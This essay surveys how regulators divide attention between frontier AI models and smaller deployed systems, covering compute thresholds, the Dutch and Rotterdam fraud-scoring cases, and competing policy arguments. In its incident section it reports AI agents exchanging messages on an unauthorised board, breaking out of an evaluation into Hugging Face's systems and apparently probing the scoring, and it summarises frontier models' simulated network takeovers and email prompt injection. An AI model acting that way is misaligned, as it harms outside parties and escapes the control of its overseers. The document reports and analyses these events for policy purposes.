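# Large AI systems and smaller ones that can still cause serious harm: how regulators divide their attention

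## Large and small AI systems, and the harms each can do

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how to divide their attention between the few very large, most advanced models and the far more numerous smaller programs already used in offices, hospitals and banks. In tests run in spring 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) from the American company Anthropic, took over a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a small scoring program to pick out childcare-benefit claims for investigation, during an anti-fraud campaign in which officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, according to Amnesty International's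 *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Regulators have limited staff, so time spent testing frontier models reduces the time available for auditing benefit offices. The two jobs also call for different skills and evidence.

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The Institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next-best model. Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) that a month later a newer version finished the same network in six of ten attempts, and finished a second network, which no earlier model had finished, in three of ten. But the testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending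 the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The Institute therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access.

The Dutch program scored each application for the risk that it contained errors, and the score depended partly on whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. When an application was selected for review, payments stopped at once. An official who could not see the reasons for the score then reviewed the file and could label the parent a fraudster. A missing signature was enough for the office to demand back everything it had paid. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for what it called discriminatory handling of applicants' nationality data, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

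Amnesty International lists the program as one cause of the scandal, alongside harsh recovery rules and the government's failure to act on warnings. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, considers the extent of the program's role unclear. The number of victims is also disputed. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that about 69,000 people applied for redress and that the government recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. Three months after that count, the newspaper NRC, citing seven insiders and internal memos, reported that at least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation were not really victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

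### Models, systems and training compute

Both programs fall under the European Union's AI Act, the most extensive AI law in force. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems of any size that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define a model as its trained weights and source code, and a system as the model plus everything around it, such as the user interface or calls to other programs. They add that no common dividing line between the two exists and that regulators need to draw one.

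A welfare-fraud program in Rotterdam, the second-largest Dutch city, illustrates the difference between a model and a system, and its details are known because the city gave the model to Lighthouse Reports. The model is a file of 500 decision trees. Each tree puts a person through up to nine questions, drawn from 315 recorded facts that include age, language skills and case workers' subjective remarks, and assigns a value at the end. Each new tree is built to correct the errors of the trees before it, and the values are combined into a score between 0 and 1. The system was this file plus what officials did with it. From 2017 to 2021 they ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year, some of them with home visits. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 percent better at predicting fraud than picking people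 at random. It did harm because officials used its scores to decide whom to investigate, and could cut or end a person's benefits afterward.

Mythos Preview, too, would have been a weaker attacker if it had been allowed fewer tokens, the short pieces of text that such models read and write. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the results kept improving up to that limit.

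Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. An algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step until the model's outputs fit a body of data better. Rotterdam's data consisted of 12,707 past investigations, each labelled as fraud or no fraud (PS News, 2023). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers. FLOP counts operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

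Heim and Koessler give an example that conveys the scale. The A100, a chip that the American company Nvidia makes for AI work, has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running for a week executes

312 × 10¹² × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Dividing a model's training compute by that figure gives the number of chip-weeks needed to train it. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 53,000 chip-weeks, or a little over five weeks in a data centre with 10,000 A100s. One that takes 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 530,000 chip-weeks, or about a year in the same data centre. Real training runs take longer because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of rated speed, the five-week run would take thirteen weeks.

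Rotterdam's model is at the opposite end of the scale. Reading each of 315 facts in 12,707 records once for each of 500 trees makes about two billion readings. Allowing a generous thousand operations per reading gives a total of 2 × 10¹² FLOP, which a single A100 at rated speed would finish in under a hundredth of a second. This estimate is rough, but an error of a factor of a thousand would hardly matter, because a model of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about five trillion times as much computation.

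The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, and extra duties follow from that. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", in the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, so a scoring program would fall outside this rule however much computing went into it. California and New York set the threshold in their frontier-model laws at 10²⁶, the same figure as in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

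Measuring the computing used to train a model requires a rule about what to include. The AI Act's preamble includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model, which means training a finished model further to adapt it. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would have to recalculate the total each time.

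Lawmakers chose these thresholds as proxies for danger because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before anyone has tested what the model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and proposes using it as a first filter. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes the threshold as an initial one that regulators should adjust over time and supplement with tests of capability.

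### Three kinds of smaller system

The largest systems are the most compute-intensive general-purpose models of the day and the products that companies build on them. Policy researchers Toner and Fist pointed out in 2023 that these systems make up a small fraction of the AI in use. All other AI systems count as smaller systems and have little else in common.

Most programs that make decisions about people are narrow decision systems, which score, sort or decide one kind of case. Rotterdam's model, for example, can only rank welfare recipients.

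Compact models are general-purpose, like the largest ones, but small enough to run on consumer hardware. One example is the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. It is also an open-weight model, meaning that Google has published the trained parameters and anyone can run and alter them. A common approximation is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter per token of training text. A four-billion-parameter model trained on four trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²), or roughly 10²³ FLOP. That is about 500 chip-weeks on the A100, and a hundredth of the European threshold.

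Specialised scientific models learn from data in one scientific field, such as protein or DNA sequences. AlphaFold, which predicts the shape a protein folds into, is the best known. Toner and Fist found such models hard to classify. They wrote that an advanced version of a narrow model like AlphaFold could pose serious risks, but that this type of model differs greatly from the large general-purpose models people usually have in mind when they discuss the frontier.

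### Probability, severity and the number of people exposed

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Koessler and colleagues use the same definition. Severity can be measured in deaths, injuries or money. In the simplest case, risk is probability multiplied by severity, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 euros is an expected loss of 100 euros.

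For a system in use, the product needs a third factor, because the same small chance of harm recurs each time someone uses the system or becomes subject to it. American aviation rules show how regulators handle this. As Koessler and colleagues report, they cap the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. How many such failures a year brings then depends on how many hours the whole fleet flies. In general:

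expected harm per year = number of exposures × probability of harm at each exposure × severity of each harm

The following two examples use invented numbers, chosen to make the expected harms equal. In the first, a benefits office runs a million claims a year through a scoring program. One claim in a hundred leads to a false accusation, and each false accusation costs a family 10,000 euros, so the expected harm is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 million euros a year. In the second, a frontier model has one chance in a hundred, each year, of enabling a cyberattack that does ten billion euros of damage, so the expected harm is 0.01 × 10,000,000,000 = 100 million euros a year.

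The two problems differ for a regulator even when their expected harm is equal. About 10,000 false accusations occur every year, so an auditor can count them and check whether a new rule has reduced them. The cyberattack will probably not happen this year or next, and without one to observe, nobody can tell whether its probability is one in a hundred or one in a thousand, though the difference changes the expected harm tenfold. Koessler and colleagues therefore regard present estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable. There is also an ethical objection to comparing expected harm, because it treats one enormous loss and many moderate ones as interchangeable. Someone who cares about how harm is distributed, or whether a society can recover from it, may reject this.

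The Dutch scandal shows how harm can add up when many people are affected. California's frontier law treats harm as catastrophic when a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over one billion dollars of damage. Dutch parents have received a little over 40,000 euros each on average, according to Rijksoverheid, which comes to about 1.7 billion euros for 43,000 recognised victims. If NRC is right that 20,000 of them should not count, the total at the same average is still about 900 million euros. Compensation is only a rough measure of damage, and the scoring program was one cause among several. Still, the sum is of the same order as California's damage threshold, although it built up from wrongs to individual families, none of which would come near that threshold alone.

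Severity per event is also independent of the size of the model. Germany's network regulator, in Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, names email spam filters, product suggestions and customer-service chatbots among the great majority of AI applications that present no particular risk. A spam filter is usually small. A customer-service chatbot may well run on a frontier model, and its mistakes remain those of a customer-service chatbot. Crossing size with severity gives four combinations, all of which can occur:

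| | Mild harm per event | Grave harm per event |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest systems** | A customer-service chatbot built on a frontier model gives a wrong delivery date | An attacker uses a frontier model to take over a weakly defended company network |
| **Smaller systems** | A spam filter hides a wanted email | Officials act on a faulty fraud score and a family loses its income; someone misuses an advanced biological model |

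Large models, meaning those built with a lot of computing, may do grave harm to people often enough to justify a rule about them, but that must be shown with evidence because it doesn't follow from the definition. Smaller systems can also do grave harm. A fraud score can ruin thousands of households, one at a time. Misuse of a biological model, if such a model were capable enough, could kill many people at once.

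Different readings of these facts lead to three positions on where regulators should look. The first is that they should concentrate on the largest systems, because the gravest harms are likely to appear there first. The second is that they should regulate AI by what people use it for, whatever its size, because smaller systems are already injuring many people. The third is that some small models could themselves cause a catastrophe, and that a compute threshold would miss these models and a list of everyday uses might too.

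## The case for concentrating on the largest systems

The argument for watching the largest systems most closely took its present shape in 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 other researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies published the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one trained on data broad enough for developers to adapt it to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous abilities are helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

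The definition covers models that might have such abilities as well as those that do, because many of the proposed checks must happen before anyone knows whether a model has them. It leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues reason that someone who builds a model to find toxic compounds intends the harm or at least foresees it, so more targeted laws can deal with them. The developer of a general-purpose model, however, may not know what it can do.

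Many AI rules that governments had adopted or proposed by 2023 applied to particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules were worthwhile but expected them to miss some of the most serious risks. They gave three reasons, which they called the unexpected capabilities problem, the deployment safety problem and the proliferation problem.

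### Unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation

The unexpected capabilities problem is that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A language model's average error in predicting text tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing, parameters and data, but its skill at a particular task can improve suddenly. Researchers have observed such jumps in arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, although others have disputed the pattern. Abilities also grow after release, when users fine-tune a model, connect it to a search engine or discover that it does better when asked to reason step by step. Nobody can test for every task a general-purpose model might perform. A regulator who inspects only hospitals and police forces will therefore miss a criminal who finds a dangerous ability in an ordinary chatbot.

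The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model open to the public. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email to make the AI assistant that processes it pass on its owner's private data. Harmful requests often look the same as legitimate ones. For example, a company and a propagandist may ask for persuasive copy in the same words.

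The proliferation problem is that models spread to people whom regulators cannot reach. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse such a model than could build it. Models spread through publication, theft and imitation. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the parameters of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. The next month, a Stanford University team spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT.

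Each problem makes the others worse. A developer who does not know that a model has a dangerous ability cannot build a safeguard against it, and may publish the model's parameters in good faith. Nobody can then recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation has to begin while a model is in development. They proposed registering large training projects, assessing risks with outside experts, setting binding safety standards and possibly requiring licences.

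### The argument in five steps

To turn these problems into a reason for concentrating on the *largest* models, one also needs a claim about computing. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Models trained with more computing are generally more capable.
2. New dangerous capabilities therefore appear first in the largest models.
3. Some of the harm that these capabilities make possible would be catastrophic and irreversible.
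4. Few companies build such models, so a regulator can oversee all of them at a low cost relative to the risk.
5. A regulator can act before a company releases such a model, and often can do little afterwards.

Anderljung and colleagues link compute to capability by pointing to the smooth fall in prediction error as training compute increases. Transformer's autumn 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, even though a smaller model sometimes beat a larger one. Neither source treats the link as exact. Better data and algorithms also raise performance, which is one reason Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter.

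The essay in Transformer addresses what it calls "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but some may soon acquire. If such abilities come with scale, a regulator can look for them by testing each new generation of the largest models. The essay proposes a threshold above the compute of the most advanced existing model and below that of its expected successor. If tests of the successor find nothing dangerous, the regulator raises the threshold and waits for the next generation. The method depends on dangerous abilities increasing with general ability. It would fail for an ability that came mainly from special training data, as might happen with a model trained on biological sequences.

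The claim about catastrophe is that some harms are irreversible as well as large. A benefits office can repay a family it has wrongly accused, even if late and incompletely. Anderljung and colleagues put at the top of their scale of risk an assistant that could design a new pathogen and order its manufacture without human help, and so start a pandemic as severe as COVID-19, which no later correction would undo. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a less extreme example in September 2026. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported his view that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) could become capable of shutting down the internet in as little as six months and cause billions of dollars in damage. This was a forecast, and his company sells such agents.

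On this argument, overseeing the largest systems takes few resources because few companies develop them. According to the essay in Transformer, there are only a handful, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and because training with more compute costs more, a compute threshold selects companies that can afford the tests. Without a threshold, a regulator looking for dangerous capabilities would have to test thousands of models that almost certainly lack them. The argument will weaken if competitive models become cheaper to build. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has said that this cost appears to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Anderljung and colleagues listed this among their uncertainties, and wrote that if millions of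 people could build such models, regulators might do better to control how people use them and to prepare defences.

The case for acting early rests on the difference between a model that a company runs on its own computers and one whose parameters are public. The company can restrict the first, monitor its users or withdraw it. It can do none of this for the second. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted the result of a risk assessment to decide how a company may release a model:

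| Result of the assessment | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| No severe risk | Release the model without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | Release it with limits on who may receive the parameters, and watch it for perhaps a year |
| Severe risk in some uses, safe in others | Release it with identity checks on users, bans on certain applications and close monitoring |
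| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | Keep it from release, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Canadian research institute Mila, put much of this case to a Canadian parliamentary committee on 5 February 2024. The committee was studying Bill C-27, whose AI provisions the government wanted to extend to general-purpose systems. Rick Perkins, a committee member, asked whether that went too far, and mentioned a company in his constituency that was training an AI system to tell scallops from surf clams. Bengio replied that general-purpose systems needed particular attention because they "could be the most dangerous if misused" and because the uncertainty about their harms was greatest, according to openparliament.ca. He also expected stricter oversight to push developers towards specialised systems, which most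 users in business, science and medicine want anyway and which he considered much safer.

In his opening statement to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (*Evidence*, 2024), Bengio asked for a registry of systems above a certain level of capability. Developers would have to register a system and demonstrate its safety before they finished training it. This would place the burden of proof on companies with billions to spend and spare the taxpayer. Bengio was giving his expert judgement and offered the committee no measurements. Todd Bailey, general counsel of the organisation Scale AI, disagreed with him in the same study. Speaking for himself, Bailey called the focus on general-purpose technology "a little bit misguided" because smaller language models could do some of the same harm (openparliament.ca).

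### Cyberattack tests in 2026

The 2024 essay in Transformer listed catastrophic cyberattacks among the risks that did not yet exist but might soon. Two years later, cybersecurity is the most direct test of the claim that dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models.

Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level hacking exercises that the AI Security Institute uses. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of them, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. It completed the 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, a result compatible with an underlying success rate between about 7 and 65 percent. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, only the newer version of Mythos finished the second network, which represented an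 industrial control system. An attack on a real industrial control system could do physical damage.

The Institute then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, stronger security controls and automated protection on its machines. Its builders did not plant a route through the defences, and they predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it without human help.

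Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut off a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If a model's true success rate were 78 percent, it would have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, and a lower rate would make that less likely still. In April the best model had usually failed against a much weaker network.

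These results fit the claim that the newest and most advanced general-purpose models acquire dangerous abilities first. They also illustrate the unexpected capabilities problem, since the people who built the test misjudged how long it would last. They are weaker evidence that *training compute* is the cause, because the Institute compared successive commercial models, which differ in data and training methods as well as compute. It also did not test a large sample of small models on Zero Energy to establish that they fail.

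A compute threshold makes oversight cheaper mostly by saving specialists' time. A median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra used 168 dollars' worth of tokens and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve such runs cost about 2,000 dollars, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The main expense is paying experts to design the network and interpret the results. A regulator that already had the network could therefore test more models on it fairly cheaply.

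Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company in several respects. The Institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. No security staff were watching, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than the testers had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises on cyber defence, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

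OpenAI had reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra before the Institute published. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. Axios reported that month that OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI chose both the level and the restrictions itself, but its assessment agrees with what a government tester found three months later. The restrictions are also an example of a developer limiting a capability before general release, as the argument for early action recommends.

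Developers can decline to take part in a voluntary system. Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute for testing before release, which the legal news service Mondaq describes as a first for a major model, and the British government could not compel it to do so. A regulator can act before release only if the law gives it access to the model.

### The Hugging Face incident

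In July 2026, AI agents did real harm outside a test. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of a large group of its agents, and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

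METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Based on the record, METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, more than to steal the answers.

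The known harm was unauthorised access to one company's systems, which is serious for the company and its customers but far below the level that California's law calls catastrophic. The timing matters more for the argument, because the agents did the damage during an evaluation, the kind of pre-release testing that proponents recommend. A rule that took effect only when a company put a product on the market would have come too late. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted oversight to begin during development, and the incident supports that part of their proposal better than it supports a check at release.

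In September Ferguson rejected descriptions of agents that "break loose" and said that reviews of several incidents had shown the systems carrying out instructions, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He would hold the developers who gave the instructions liable under existing law. But instructions can be too loose, and METR's finding that the agents communicated on an unauthorised board suggests that OpenAI had not controlled how they pursued the task. The company failed to keep its agents inside the test, whether one calls this autonomy or negligence.

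### From capability to harm

No frontier model has yet caused the kind of catastrophe the argument predicts, and we cannot judge from test results alone how likely one is. According to the AI Security Institute, even after a model succeeds in a test, a real attacker would still have to get past the model's safeguards and the developer's monitoring, gain initial access to the target's network, and evade the target's security team or act before it can respond.

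Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a one-in-five chance of getting past each of these three barriers. Even with a model that always takes over a network once inside, only one attempt in 125 succeeds. But at 168 dollars each, 125 attempts would cost 21,000 dollars, a small sum for an organised criminal group. In practice, a defence that stops one attempt will often stop the next, so repetition helps less than this suggests. The calculation also leaves out the help that models can give defenders. Anderljung and colleagues noted that automated searching for weaknesses could benefit defence more than attack, provided that defenders find and repair the weaknesses first.

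Reports of real-world harm are harder to interpret. Engadget reports that an "AI-powered hack" disabled some online services for days at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. It does not say which model the attackers used or how much it helped. They might have succeeded with a small model or no model at all.

In biology, the randomised evidence goes against the argument. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether access to language models from mid-2025 improved the work of 153 novices in a biology laboratory, and found no significant effect. A trial like this is a better test of real-world danger than a written examination, because a model may answer questions about laboratory work well without enabling a beginner to do it.

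However, the trial cannot show that the effect was zero. If the participants were split evenly into two groups and half of the unassisted group succeeded at a task, the assisted group's success rate would have to be about 16 percentage points higher for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial could easily miss a smaller improvement, which might matter if many people tried. The models were also more than a year old by the end of 2026, and results on hacking tests changed completely in that time. Because the participants were novices, the results are little guide to what a trained biologist could do with the same help. The trial is still evidence against the claim that the models of 2025 could already turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

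Anderljung and colleagues had less evidence in 2023, when they wrote that such capabilities were starting to emerge. One of their examples was a drug-discovery program that researchers had used to identify toxic molecules, a narrow system of the kind their own definition of frontier AI excludes.

### Is the danger speculative?

Critics of the focus on frontier models can accept all the test results and still object that regulators would be assigning scarce staff to harm that has not happened, while other systems harm people now. Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026), an opinion column, dismisses even the Hugging Face incident as a security test that exposed a security failure, "which is why tests exist". It compares the incident to a crash test in which the dummy goes through the windscreen, after which engineers redesign the seat belt and nobody bans cars. The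 comparison is not quite fair, because the incident reached beyond the test to Hugging Face, a real company that had no part in the evaluation.

A better reply draws on the "evidence dilemma" described in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). If governments act before the evidence arrives, they may fix ineffective rules in law, but if they wait for it, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report argues that risks that were hypothetical a year earlier are now documented concerns, because models have found and exploited unknown software weaknesses and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It presents California's frontier law as a way to reduce the dilemma, because the law makes companies disclose how they manage risk and gives the state means to check what they disclose.

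The essay in Transformer offers a similar answer. The regulator would test every model above the compute threshold but restrict only those that prove dangerous in testing. Society gets a warning if the fears are right and pays for some unnecessary tests if they are wrong. This is a good argument for testing and reporting, which are cheap and produce the missing evidence. It is a weaker argument for licensing or a deliberate slowdown, because those impose large costs before testing has shown any danger.

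Ferguson prefers to hold developers liable after harm occurs, which requires no prediction and gives them a reason to be careful. But no company can pay for damage greater than its assets, and compensation cannot help people who have died. The case for acting in advance is therefore strongest where the harm would be both very large and irreversible. It is much weaker for an ordinary data breach, which courts and existing regulators can deal with.

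### Do the rules protect large companies?

The other common objection is about motive. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and for outside evaluators to check whether companies keep their safety commitments. Competition law normally forbids rivals from making such agreements, so he asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported a slowdown.

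Ferguson responded within days that companies which ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", as Godoy reported. Mondaq quotes him calling this "moat digging". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety.

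The costs of compliance, such as lawyers, auditors and paperwork, barely grow with the size of the company. Suppose they come to $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $20 million would spend half. A large company might therefore welcome a rule that costs it money if the same rule keeps competitors away.

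Those who favour compute thresholds answer that the threshold spares small companies this burden. Only developers that can already afford enormous training runs have to comply, and the essay in Transformer argues that the alternative, testing every model for dangerous capabilities, would ruin many startups. This is a good answer for startups, but it is less reassuring for a middle-sized company about to cross the threshold, which would face the costs just as it began to compete with the leaders. Regulators would also have to raise the threshold as training runs grow, or it would gradually catch companies that are far from the frontier.

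Ferguson criticized combining regulation with permission to coordinate, but a government can adopt either without the other. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse but still propose a way to structure talks on AI safety. A company's self-interest is also weak evidence of whether its product is dangerous. The AI Security Institute, which sells no models, found the Astra models' hacking skills without relying on OpenAI's claims.

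Industry influence over the content of the rules is harder to prevent. Regulators need expert knowledge of the most advanced models, and most of the people who have it work for the companies that build them. Of the six lead contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*, two worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. The paper warns that rules based on industry expertise may favour industry, and that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold the licences. It recommends institutions that can resist private interests, and early advice from academics and civil society. Because there are few developers, a regulator can watch them easily, but it also depends on them for much of what it knows. Government testing bodies with their own staff and test networks, and a legal right of access, would reduce that dependence.

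## The case for regulating deployed systems whatever their size

Between 2013 and 2015, software at Michigan's unemployment insurance agency issued tens of thousands of fraud findings, most of them wrong. Government testers with full access to every frontier developer would have had no reason to examine that software. People who start from cases like this one argue that regulators should not use model size to decide what to watch, because harm depends on where an organisation uses a system, whom it affects, and what a person can do about a bad decision.

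According to van der Geest's *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (2025), compute thresholds assume that more computing makes a model more capable and that a more capable model does more harm. Van der Geest, who works on digital rights at the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, disputes both assumptions. She challenges the second with an imagined immigration office that screens asylum applications with a small language model. An applicant could be denied protection or a reunion with family because of a wrong output. The danger comes from the seriousness of the decision and the fact that no one checks it, and using a larger model would not remove it.

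She wants regulators to ask which decisions a model informs, whom they affect and what safeguards exist, and to write separate requirements for fields such as health care, criminal justice and finance. She would still consider training compute, alongside capability tests and assessments of real-world impact, but she objects to making it the main input.

Cases of small systems doing harm do not prove that size is a poor guide to *catastrophic* harm, and a supporter of compute thresholds could accept every case in this section. Anyone who wants regulators to assign scarce staff to everyday systems must also show that these systems do enough harm, with little enough oversight, to justify it.

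### Regulating use instead of development

Jeremy Howard, a computer scientist who co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai, opposes safety rules for models altogether. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, he argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device will never do harm, any more than a manufacturer can build a computer that cannot send a blackmail threat. Anyone who holds a model's parameters can fine-tune it for a new purpose, so a developer whom the law requires to make the model itself safe can comply only by keeping the model private and selling access through a narrow, controlled service.

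Howard thinks this remedy could be worse than the danger. If AI became extremely powerful, the few people with full access would have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Rivals would steal the parameters or train their own model, and he put the cost of training a leading model at the time at about $100 million. He would instead hold people liable for harmful uses, protect sensitive facilities such as chemical laboratories, and make anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure disclose it. He also supports special rules for high-risk applications. A year later, in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) applied the same distinction to SB 1047, a Californian bill on large models, and recommended that legislators regulate systems rather than models.

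Howard reasons that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. This step in his argument is weak. A model that isn't running cannot cause harm, but developers run their models while building them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Howard defines use as making a model part of a system, so the evaluation counts as use and his principle can cover it. But a rule on use would then have to apply inside the laboratory before release, which would make it much like the rules on development that he rejects.

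Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A criminal may use a model to search social media profiles, pick targets and write the messages, and none of these tasks is malicious on its own. A model asked for a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud. Anderljung and colleagues had concluded from the same problem that regulators must act before release, but Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong further downstream, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

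They support their preference for sector rules with the history of self-driving cars. American regulators could revoke a company's licence to operate, and the companies with better safety practices did better commercially. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had been more cautious. They concede that social media went differently, because researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators were slow to act. Benefit decisions have a somewhat similar problem. Their errors are harder to notice than a car crash, because a wrongly accused claimant looks the same as a fraudster in the agency's records.

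The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, shares the concern about everyday harm but disagrees with Howard about who should be held responsible for it. In 2023 it objected to companies using the label "general-purpose" to argue for lighter rules or none. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, had in effect exempted the developers of such models. AI Now argued that a developer's choices of data and design determine many of the later harms, including discrimination. It wanted more scrutiny of large models, with separate duties for the developer and for the company that deploys the model.

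AI Now is more persuasive about faults that arise in training, because the customer usually cannot see or fix them. Howard's approach suits faults that the organisation using the system creates itself, as Michigan did.

### Michigan's fraud findings

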